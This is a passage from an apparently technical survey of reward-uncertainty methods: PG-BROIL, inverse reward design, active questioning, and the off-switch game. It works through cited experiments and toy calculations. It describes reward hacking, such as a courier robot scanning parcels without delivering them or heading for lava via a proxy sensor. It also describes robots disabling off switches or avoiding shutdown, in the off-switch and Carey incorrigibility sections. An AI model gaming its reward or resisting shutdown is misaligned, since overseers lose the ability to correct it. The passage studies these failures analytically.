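Before TrashBot, Javed and colleagues tested the method where they could write down the hypotheses themselves. A point-sized robot has to reach a goal, and gray areas lie on the direct route. They might be grass that is easy to cross, or grass that hides mud and holes. Each step there changes the reward by an unknown amount b:

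| Value of b | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The values of b in the table are best read as bonuses, with negative values as losses, even though the paper's formula subtracts b and the accompanying text introduces it as a penalty. Javed and colleagues say that crossing the gray areas is favourable on average but might be highly unfavourable, and their risk-neutral robot does cross them. Both facts fit only if b is a bonus. As a penalty, b would make crossing unfavourable on average, with a 5% chance of a huge windfall.

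The mean of b is +5. A robot that plans for the mean reward therefore treats b as a steady gain of 5 points per step, and CVaR over outcomes would not deter it. CVaR over the hypotheses is −500 at the 4% level that Javed and colleagues used, and an equal mix of mean and CVaR gives −247.5. The robot has to weigh this against a detour, which loses points for every step the robot spends away from the goal.

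In the experiment, robots with a high λ cut straight through the gray areas. At λ = 0.45 the robot partly avoided them, and at low values it went almost entirely around. A robot that goes around them has a 70% chance of missing a bonus. At λ = 0, training went so badly that the policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both the mean and the CVaR.

### Three preferences and a misleading feature

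TrashBot moves around a white area with a gray border. Whenever it picks up a piece of trash, a new piece appears at a random place in the white area. The designers want it to collect trash and stay out of the gray. To teach it this, one of them steered the robot by hand to produce three pairs of runs and marked the better run in each pair. One pair shows that collecting trash is good, another shows that entering the gray is bad, and the third combines both lessons.

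Each of the robot's reward hypotheses gives a weight to three features: being in the gray area, being in the white area, and picking up trash. The white feature is misleading because a run that avoids the gray area spends its time in the white area, so the preferences are also compatible with a designer who simply likes the robot to be in the white area.

To turn preferences into a posterior, Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX, a method that Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had developed for Atari games. If a hypothesis gives two runs the returns R(A) and R(B), the chance that a person prefers B is

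e^(βR(B)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B)))

where β expresses how reliable the person's choices are. With β = 1 and a one-point advantage for B, the chance is 73%. Multiplying these chances over all the pairs shows how well a hypothesis fits, and a random search collects hypotheses in proportion to their fit. This is quick because the computer only has to add up rewards along existing runs. Older methods had to work out the best policy for every hypothesis they tried.

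*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) builds on GAIL, a method in which one network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's while the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The network's output sets the agent's penalties. On simulated walking tasks, Santara and colleagues noticed that GAIL's agents had runs with very high penalties more often than the expert did. They added CVaR over runs, at 10%, and the resulting policies had thinner tails than GAIL's.

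The results for TrashBot are averages over 10 training runs with different random seeds, each tested on 100 runs of 100 steps, with standard deviations:

| Method | What it trains the robot to do | Trash collected | Steps in gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Copy the demonstrated actions | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | Resemble the demonstrations | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | The same, with CVaR over runs | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
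| Preference-based RL | Maximise the single best-fitting reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Bayesian REX | Maximise the mean reward of the posterior | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| PG-BROIL | Maximise a mix of mean and CVaR over the posterior | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

### Where the gap comes from

Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor result to its focus on chance in outcomes under one reward function. That difference is real, but the methods also received different information. RAIL, GAIL and behavioural cloning received only the better run from each pair, so they had no examples of what the designers disliked. Even the better runs were flawed. In one of them the robot circles the trash without picking it up, and a method that imitates will copy that. PG-BROIL received all six runs, the preferences between them, and a list of features that explicitly named trash.

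RAIL's CVaR term also had little randomness to act on. TrashBot's movements are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from where new trash appears and from the robot's own policy. RAIL is GAIL with the CVaR term added, so comparing the two gives a better idea of what the term contributed. From GAIL to RAIL, time in the gray fell from 3.7 steps to 2.2, though with a very wide spread, and the trash collected fell by half.

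Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL make the fairest comparison because they use the same preferences, features and inference, and differ in what they do with the posterior. The trash collected rose from 1.6 with Bayesian REX to 8.4 with PG-BROIL. Javed and colleagues looked at the learned weights to find out why. The mean reward gave white and trash roughly equal weight, so the robot could do well by wandering around the white area. But some hypotheses gave white a negative weight, and these tended to value trash more. Wandering does badly under these hypotheses, and the CVaR term emphasises them.

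This explanation omits that the trash lies in the white area, so a robot can collect it without leaving. Suppose white and trash each have a weight of 0.4. A hundred steps of wandering in the white area earn 40 points, and picking up eight pieces of trash along the way raises the total to 43.2. The best policy under the mean reward would therefore collect trash too. Bayesian REX's robot apparently didn't find that policy, because the extra reward for trash was small next to the reward for staying in the white area. Much of PG-BROIL's advantage here may therefore come from a clearer training signal. That is useful in practice, but it isn't a case where a harmful policy scores best on mean reward and CVaR rules it out.

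The gray-area result is less secure than the trash result. In an appendix, Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL again over 100 runs, and it collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the gray area. GAIL with 82 times as much training spent only 0.35 steps there but still collected only 3.3 pieces.

PG-BROIL also had help on TrashBot. The main results are for the best λ, 0.8, and finding it required using the true reward, by measuring trash and gray steps directly. In a boxing game, where PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7, the best λ was 0.3, so a designer who doesn't know the true reward would have to guess. More importantly, the designers supplied the right features. No weighting of gray, white and trash could have represented any other kind of harm. Brown, Niekum and Petrik acknowledge this kind of limit, writing that their method does not guarantee safety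 because it is robust only to the agent's uncertainty over its own learned representation of the reward.

The scale of each hypothesis's rewards also matters. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves its best policy unchanged but can move that hypothesis into or out of the tail. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, without bounds on the rewards, every policy looks unboundedly bad under some reward function that fits the demonstrations. Javed and colleagues avoided this by making the absolute values of the weights in each hypothesis add up to 1. But that gives all the hypotheses similar stakes, so the robot cannot represent a case like the courier's, in which one hypothesis involves losses over a hundred times larger than any in the other.

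### A region that nobody demonstrated

The Reacher experiment is a better test of caution about the goal. A jointed arm has to move its tip to a target on a table that also has a red region. Javed and colleagues gave the learner five preferences over runs. In those runs, the red region was never close to the target, and the arm never entered the region. They then trained and tested policies in new layouts, where the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The hypotheses had two features, one for the target and one for the region.

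Every hypothesis in the posterior valued the target highly. The weight of the red region ranged from −1 to +1 because no run gave any evidence about it. Its average happened to be positive, so the region counted as slightly good under the mean reward. Over three seeds, with 200 steps per run, Bayesian REX's arm spent 13.5 steps in the region and 94.5 on the target. PG-BROIL's arm, with CVaR at 10% and λ = 0.15, spent 1.7 steps in the region and 102.0 on the target. The difference on the target is well within the spread, and the spread for the region is also large. Still, in this case maximizing the mean reward favoured the wrong thing, and using the tail over hypotheses corrected it. This was possible because the designers had given the region its own feature.

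RAIL's arm mostly failed to do the task, spending only 4.6 steps on the target, so the low 2.1 steps it spent in the region aren't good evidence of caution.

### Later tests

These results date from 2020 and 2021. Some later work applies the same mathematics to uncertainty about the environment instead of the goal. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) derives a policy gradient for a broad family of risk measures over a posterior on transition probabilities. For language models, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a cautious score from entropic risk over possible rewards and suggests CVaR for heavy-tailed posteriors. They stress that such a score is only as informative as the posterior, and they report no experiments.

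Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran a direct comparison in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated 100 random grids, showed a learner five short demonstrations in each, and inferred a posterior over rewards with three methods. For each posterior, they trained one policy on the mean over the hypotheses and another on the 10% CVaR. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last column gives the average over the worst 10% of hypotheses in ValueWalk's posterior, the most accurate one.

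| Inference method | Policy trained on | True return | Worst 10% of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |

With the two good posteriors, caution improved the tail very little and did not clearly improve true return. This is a much weaker result than TrashBot's, but the grids left little room for improvement because their rewards follow a bell curve, with nothing like a 5% chance of −500. AVRIL's posterior was badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Caution helped a great deal there, turning a worse-than-random policy into a mediocre one. It did not make up for the poor inference, because both other methods did far better even without caution.

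Bajgar and colleagues also found that a cautious agent would rate the best policy under the true reward very poorly. That policy scores −4.1 over the worst 10% of hypotheses because it passes through places that the demonstrations gave little information about. An agent that only hedges will keep avoiding such places, even when they are fine.

Two recent robotics papers have the robot ask instead. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that the demonstrations leave undetermined, tells the person in plain language that it is unsure about, say, the distance to a laptop, and requests new demonstrations that account for it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs people's attention to such features while they compare runs. A robot like this could find out whether the red region is harmful and use or avoid it accordingly. But *Asking Smarter Questions* also assumes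 that the robot starts with a set of candidate features.

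## Lavaland: treating the written reward as evidence

TrashBot's designers showed it what they wanted by comparing runs. More often, designers write a reward function, try it in a few settings, and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) proposes that the robot treat the resulting function as evidence about the true reward and interpret it in light of the settings where the designers tried it.

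In Lavaland, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot arrives somewhere with lava. The written reward gives every kind of ground a value, including lava, but nothing in the tests depended on lava's value, so the designer had no reason to get it right.

### From a written reward to a posterior

The method describes a route ξ by its features φ(ξ), for instance how many cells of each terrain it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the return of a route is w·φ(ξ). Suppose the designer writes the weights w̃, and the robot following them on the training map produces the features φ̃ on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces on the training map, as judged by the true weights w*:

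P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

Here β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a hypothesis that valued all behaviour highly would look like a good fit.

An invented example shows what the formula does. On the training map, the robot can reach the target by crossing eight cells of dirt or four cells of grass. The designer could write a reward that sends it over either one, and writes the reward that sends it over the dirt. The four hypotheses start out equally likely, each values dirt at −1 per cell, and β is 0.5.

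| Weights per cell | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of writing the "dirt" reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3, lava −100 | −8 | −12 | 88% | 44% |
| Grass −3, lava +100 | −8 | −12 | 88% | 44% |
| Grass −1, lava −100 | −8 | −4 | 12% | 6% |
| Grass −1, lava +100 | −8 | −4 | 12% | 6% |

The robot now has good evidence that grass is worse than dirt, but it has learned nothing about lava. Neither route contains lava, so the formula multiplies the lava weight by zero.

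The robot can cross eight cells of dirt or take a shortcut across two cells of dirt and one of lava. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that plans on the mean reward scores the shortcut at −2 and drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample hypotheses from the posterior and pick the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. This rule is harsher than CVaR over hypotheses. The shortcut's worst case is −102, so the robot stays on the dirt.

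On realistic problems, Z(w) takes the most computation because the robot must solve a new planning problem for each reward the designer might have written. The paper tries two approximations. One sums over a random sample of possible rewards. The other infers the reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour φ̃.

### Four versions of Lavaland

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell, and compared their method with a literal agent that maximised the written reward.

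In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The designer never had a reason to set the lava weight properly, so the reward leaves out the harm from lava.

Another version models reward hacking. The robot has two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training, so the designer could have put the weight on either one without changing the robot's behaviour. On the test map, lava registers as grass on the first sensor and as a target on the second. An agent that takes the written reward literally may head for the lava if that reward relies on the second sensor. Under the posterior, rewards that rely on the first sensor are just as likely, and they score lava only as grass. The real target scores well under both kinds of reward, so the cautious robot goes there.

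In both versions, the robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal agent, and the paper describes the avoidance as reliable. It shows the rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures. The literal agent's weights were random in both versions, so it would sometimes have had a negative lava weight by chance.

The two remaining versions are harder because the robot has no lava feature. It sees 50 numbers per cell and doesn't convert them into terrain labels. Each terrain produces a different distribution of numbers. The designer wants a target to score +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. One way to write this reward is to take 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fit a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to those scores. Lava then gets an arbitrary score. But many other weightings would have produced the same behaviour in training, and some of them penalise lava.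 The cautious robot therefore avoided lava about as well as it did when it had a lava feature.

The other way is to train a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and to attach the scores to the labels. Every method did worse with this. The classifier has to give lava one of these three labels, and on a whole map it will quite likely label at least one lava cell as a target, which misleads the literal agent. Inverse reward design has a different problem, because the designer's reward now depends on the 50 numbers in a way that no weighted sum can match exactly. It has to find a weighted sum that reproduces the behaviour and estimate how uncertain that sum is, and it did both less well. This result is the more worrying one because designers often build rewards on top of classifiers.

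### Where the zero lies

Hadfield-Menell, the paper's lead author, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that his first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. The cause was a constant that has no effect on ordinary planning.

Take the two hypotheses with lava at −100 and +100, and add 500 points to every route under the first. This changes no preference within either hypothesis. But it changes the worst cases:

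| Route | Lava −100, plus 500 | Lava +100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cells of dirt | 492 | −8 | −8 |
| Shortcut over lava | 398 | 98 | 98 |

The robot now takes the shortcut, because the hypothesis that lava is bad is never the worst one. The designer's behaviour gives no evidence about such constants, so the inference leaves them at roughly random values, which can outweigh the differences that matter.

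The remedy is to choose a reference point and shift each hypothesis so that the reference has a value of zero under all of them. If the dirt route is the reference, the shortcut scores −94 under one hypothesis and +106 under the other, and the robot stays on the dirt. If the shortcut is the reference, the dirt route scores +94 and −106, and the robot crosses the lava. With two options, the robot leaves the reference only if the alternative scores higher under every sampled hypothesis. The choice of reference therefore determines what the robot does when the hypotheses disagree, and Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that "you have to say what to do in that case".

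The paper's appendix compares three choices. Setting the reward for the robot's starting position to zero inclines it to stay where it is, which is sensible in a park but dangerous on a motorway. Setting the reward for the average features of the training behaviour to zero makes it fall back on what it did in training. The third choice scores each route against all the other routes available under the same hypothesis. The training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. This makes the method partly a form of conservatism. Like the version of BROIL that subtracts the demonstrator's return, it depends on the familiar behaviour being acceptable.

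### A new worst case at every step

The appendix also compares two ways of taking the minimum. The robot can find the worst hypothesis for a whole route, or it can find the worst one separately at each step:

whole route: maximise over ξ the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

each step: maximise over ξ the sum over t of (the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ))

Suppose the sample contains two hypotheses. One values lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other swaps these values. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both hypotheses, so the whole-route rule treats it as harmless, while the step-by-step rule scores it at −20.

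In Lavaland, the step-by-step rule was substantially more robust than the whole-route rule, although Chow and colleagues rejected an adversary that can do its worst at every step as too conservative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is related to the small number of sampled hypotheses. The whole-route rule works well only if one sampled hypothesis gives bad weights to all the dangerous terrains at once. With three unfamiliar terrains and 20 samples, each terrain might independently have a 10% chance of a very bad weight in any one sample. There would then be about a 2% chance that at least one sample gives all three very bad weights, but about a 68% chance that each terrain gets a very bad weight in at least one sample.

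The drawback is that the robot may be planning against a combination of weights that none of its hypotheses contains. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a formal rule related to the step-by-step one. It applies a risk measure at each step to a posterior over unknown transitions or rewards. If that measure is milder than the minimum, the rule doesn't have to assume the worst case at every step.

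### The pot of gold

A robot that avoids whatever its designer never tested will also avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the inference cannot distinguish from lava because the training map contained neither.

Bajgar and colleagues show the trade-off on a small grid where the agent knows the reward of every tile except one. When it plans on the mean reward, the agent values the route across the unknown tile at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it takes the detour. Whether the detour is the better choice depends on the tile's actual reward, which the agent has no way of knowing.

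In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell conceded that, as far as the robot can tell, the strange terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the target. He defended risk aversion as a rough way to account for something the designers know but the prior leaves out, which is that surprises are more often catastrophic than wonderful. In principle, the designers could instead build this into the prior by giving disasters more probability than windfalls of the same size. A robot that maximized expected reward would then avoid lava too.

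A later experiment, in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this, although the paper presents it as a test of risk aversion. The experiment simulated a wheeled ground robot in a three-dimensional village with grass, asphalt and mud. The robot learned from a person who steered it, mostly on asphalt, in an area without mud. It then had to drive to a goal in three places with mud. The comparison method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, leaves the mud weight at its starting value of zero, which makes mud look better than grass. Each entry below averages five runs.

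| Method | Time in mud, places 1 / 2 / 3 | Path length, places 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 31% / 17% / 90% | 327 / 267 / 465 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 21% / 0% / 0% | 336 / 436 / 455 |
| Bayesian, informed prior | 6% / 0% / 0% | 343 / 431 / 493 |

The Bayesian robots avoided the mud entirely in two of the three places, though their path in one of them was over 60% longer. Ellis and colleagues designed their method to assign a terrain the lowest possible weight when uncertainty about it, measured from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.99. The uncertainty about mud was 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed one, so this worst-case planning never took effect. The robots used the average mud weights, −0.69 and −1.25, against +1 for asphalt. The prior kept them out of the mud. With the uniform prior, the possible weights ran from −2 to +1, so an untested terrain started out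 well below the weight that the demonstrations gave to asphalt.

### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to using the posterior well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to ask them. In its example, Alice is setting up an assistant that books flights. She adjusts the weights for price and stopovers until it picks the flight she wants, a $7 nonstop. She also dislikes overnight flights but forgets to say so, because the weights she has set already select the right flight. Next time, the assistant books a cheap overnight flight.

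The assistant could have learned this by asking about flights that Alice did not want. It could have offered her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She would have picked the second, showing that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was best.

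The assistant chooses questions by how much information it expects each answer to give about the true reward. This favours questions whose answer it cannot predict but which Alice could answer without hesitation. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping and on a ten-by-ten grid. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random produced better behaviour in new settings than the original method, and well-chosen questions did much better still. The answers came from a simulated person who followed the same probability model that the inference assumed, which made the test easier than it would be with a real designer.

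These questions settle the weights of things present in the training environment that did not affect the designer's final choice. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method still cannot learn about things absent from training, such as lava. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) therefore asks questions about the environments the robot meets in use, a batch at a time. On 12-by-12 grids, this method found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, counting one answer per environment. Questions about a single environment came close after about 50 answers but never fully found it. When new features appeared with each batch, the method needed about 40 answers. However, the robot's list of features already had a place for each new one, with the value fixed at zero until the feature appeared. The answers in these tests were also simulated.

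Liampas combined the questions with cautious planning. While the robot was still unsure of the reward, the cautious planner took safe routes and earned much less than a planner using the mean. The difference almost vanished once the answers had settled the reward. This is a good argument for using caution temporarily, while the robot asks its questions. Liampas also warns that an agent with a heavy enough penalty on uncertainty might choose a harmful action because it was certain of that action's reward. The courier made a similar choice when it preferred the plant's steady 6.5 points.

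### Harms that the designers tested and missed

Inverse reward design can prevent a harm that the written reward leaves out, which no tail-risk objective under that reward can do reliably. Suppose the designers had tested the courier in a town without a chemical plant. The plant's weight would then be undetermined, and a robot planning for the worst case would avoid the plant, as long as its features distinguished it from an ordinary road.

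If the test town did contain a plant, the same inference would mislead the robot. The designers watch the robot go through the plant, see the parcels arrive on time, and approve the reward. The method assumes that they approved it because the behaviour was good under the true reward, including the part about toxic residue that they never noticed. Suppose the hypothesis that the plant is worth −1,000 starts with a probability of 1%, and the only alternative reward is one that sends the robot down the road for 6 points. Even with β at 0.01, which describes a very careless designer, the probability of that hypothesis falls below one in a million. A sample of hypotheses would almost never include it. The CVaR robot from the earlier example, which avoids the plant only if this probability is at least about 1 in 40,000, would go back to using the plant.

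So testing in more places makes the robot safer only if the designers notice what it does there. Overlooking the same kind of harm in every test is a systematic mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model in which designers make random mistakes, and they say future work should allow for systematic ones.

The method has a similar record on reward hacking. It helps when the proxy and the true reward agree in training but diverge later, as with the two sensors. The courier that scans parcels as delivered without leaving the depot fits this pattern if scans and deliveries always occurred together in testing. The posterior then includes rewards for scanning and rewards for delivering, and worst-case planning favours doing both. But this requires the robot to have a feature for the parcel's real location. And if the robot had used the trick during testing and nobody noticed, the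 inference would count the trick as approved.

Both kinds of protection require some hypothesis close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot in Lavaland saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wanted, and asking more questions would not fix that. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies robots that receive orders and infer the person's preferences from them. A robot whose model leaves out things the person cares about keeps making mistakes, however many orders it receives. If enough features are missing, it may disobey even the first order, because the order looks like a mistake under every reward the robot can represent. Extra features do far less damage, as Hadfield-Menell explained on the AXRP podcast,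 because the robot eventually learns to ignore them.

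## The off-switch game: uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

In inverse reward design, the robot learns from a reward function that its designers wrote before deployment. After deployment, people complain, give new instructions or reach for the off switch, and the robot can treat all of this as further evidence about the true reward. It then has a reason to let people stop it, as long as it expects to learn something from their decision.

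### One reward, which only the human knows

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*. Both players act in the same world and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Each value of θ is a reward hypothesis. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with a probability for each value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

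In an assistance game, a robot learns to make coffee for a person who wants it every morning, without adopting her taste for it. A robot that copied her reward would try to get coffee for itself.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human also has a reason to teach. In the example with paperclips and staples, the robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Suppose the human moves first and can make two items, and she values a paperclip at 0.45 and a staple at 0.55. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.1. But if she did that here, the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 49.5. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 1, which is 0.1 less, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 0.5 more.

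Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can turn any such game into a single-agent planning problem in which the robot needs to track only the current situation and its posterior. This makes the games much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though they are still hard.

### Act, wait or stop

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question of shutdown to a single decision. The robot has an action in mind whose worth to the human, U, it does not know. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to press the switch. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

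| The robot | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that, according to the robot's posterior, U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. A rational human who knows U presses the switch only if U is negative. The three options are then worth:

Act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

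Wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Switch itself off: 0

The paper's main theorem covers every such case. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. Its advantage over the next best option is

Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)

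The expression with U > 0 is the advantage over switching off, here 8. The expression with U < 0 is the advantage over acting at once, here 4, so Δ is 4.

The robot in this calculation maximises a plain average and has no aversion to risk. It waits because it can learn from the human's decision whether U is positive while there is still time to act on that information. A robot that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves as if it were certain of the mean reward, but it can learn more when someone who knows more about the reward controls an off switch.

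The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. It still waits, but it would act if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 0.2 points. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the main results hold only if getting human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff.

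### The same switch under a fixed reward

A robot that is certain U is 10, and has noticed that people press the switch 20% of the time, has nothing to learn from them. To that robot, a press is only an interruption, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to lightning. If presses happen by chance and do not depend on U, waiting can never beat the better of the other two options.

A tail-risk objective makes this robot's motive to disable the switch stronger. The following figures are a calculation from the payoffs above:

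| What the robot knows about U | Score | Acts at once | Waits | Switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −20 | Mean | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| +10 or −20 | CVaR at 20% | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainly +10 | Mean | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Certainly +10 | CVaR at 20% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that is certain loses 2 points on average by waiting, but 10 points as measured by CVaR, because the interruptions make up all of the worst 20% of outcomes. If disabling the switch took some effort, the risk-neutral robot would accept a loss of up to 2 points to do it, and the tail-averse robot would accept up to 10. The courier robot took the back street to avoid its operator for the same reason.

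For the uncertain robot, the same risk measure discourages bypassing the human. The worst 20% of cases are now those in which the action does harm, so bypassing the human scores −20. Waiting and switching off both score 0, and giving the mean even a little weight makes waiting the better choice.

All this assumes that disabling the switch is safe for the robot. If the attempt might fail and lead to a heavy loss, risk aversion can discourage even a robot with the wrong goal from resisting. A later section discusses this idea.

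### Humans who press at the wrong moment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler pressing the switch would be weak evidence that something is wrong.

In the numerical example, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way U turns out. Waiting is then worth

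0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Deferring beats acting at once as long as the person's error rate, e, is below one third. For the robot that is 99% sure, the limit is about 2%, so a robot that confident defers only to people who are almost never wrong.

The paper derives a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead and π′ is its slope, then

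Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The term with σ² grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. The term with |μ| is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so the results don't support making robots as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

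People can also act sensibly and still fail to communicate what they want. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks already form a tower, and each player has one more to place. The human wants both remaining blocks at the side of the tower. The robot thinks she probably wants one at the side and one on top.

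She puts her block at the side. The robot reasons that anyone who wanted her shape would have to do that, while someone who wanted the other shape would do it half the time. If it initially gave her shape a 20% chance, it now gives it 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Had she put her block on top, the robot would have completed the same wrong shape by putting its own at the side. She cannot prevent this when the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

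The remedy is a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to show what they want. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would put her block on top, because that move is unambiguous. If she puts it at the side, the robot can infer that she wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, from any starting belief short of certainty, in games where the informative move loses no reward. The proof assumes a human who almost perfectly picks the informative move, and real users may not.

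### A prior that leaves out the truth

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when they are wrong. In Carey's games, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50.

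A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does. An off switch does not help, because the robot decides whether to obey it and calculates that it should not.

The same thing happens in the numerical example if the designers forget the hypothesis that U is −20. If the robot considers only +10 and +5, the action is good under both, so it can explain a press of the off switch only as a human mistake. It is still unsure which value is right, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to stop.

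Carey then hard-coded the shutdown so that the robot has to obey the switch. The human can now order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoids the situation in which the switch works if it can, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes the robots without the fault shut down as well. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off. If the robot gains even slightly from avoiding the switch, say because it can use the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch again.

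Carey concludes that designers should not make shutdown depend on an entire prior being free of errors. A small, separate module that checks for shutdown commands would be easier to verify. The robot would also need a reason to leave the module in place, and Carey leaves open how to provide one.

### Deference that runs out

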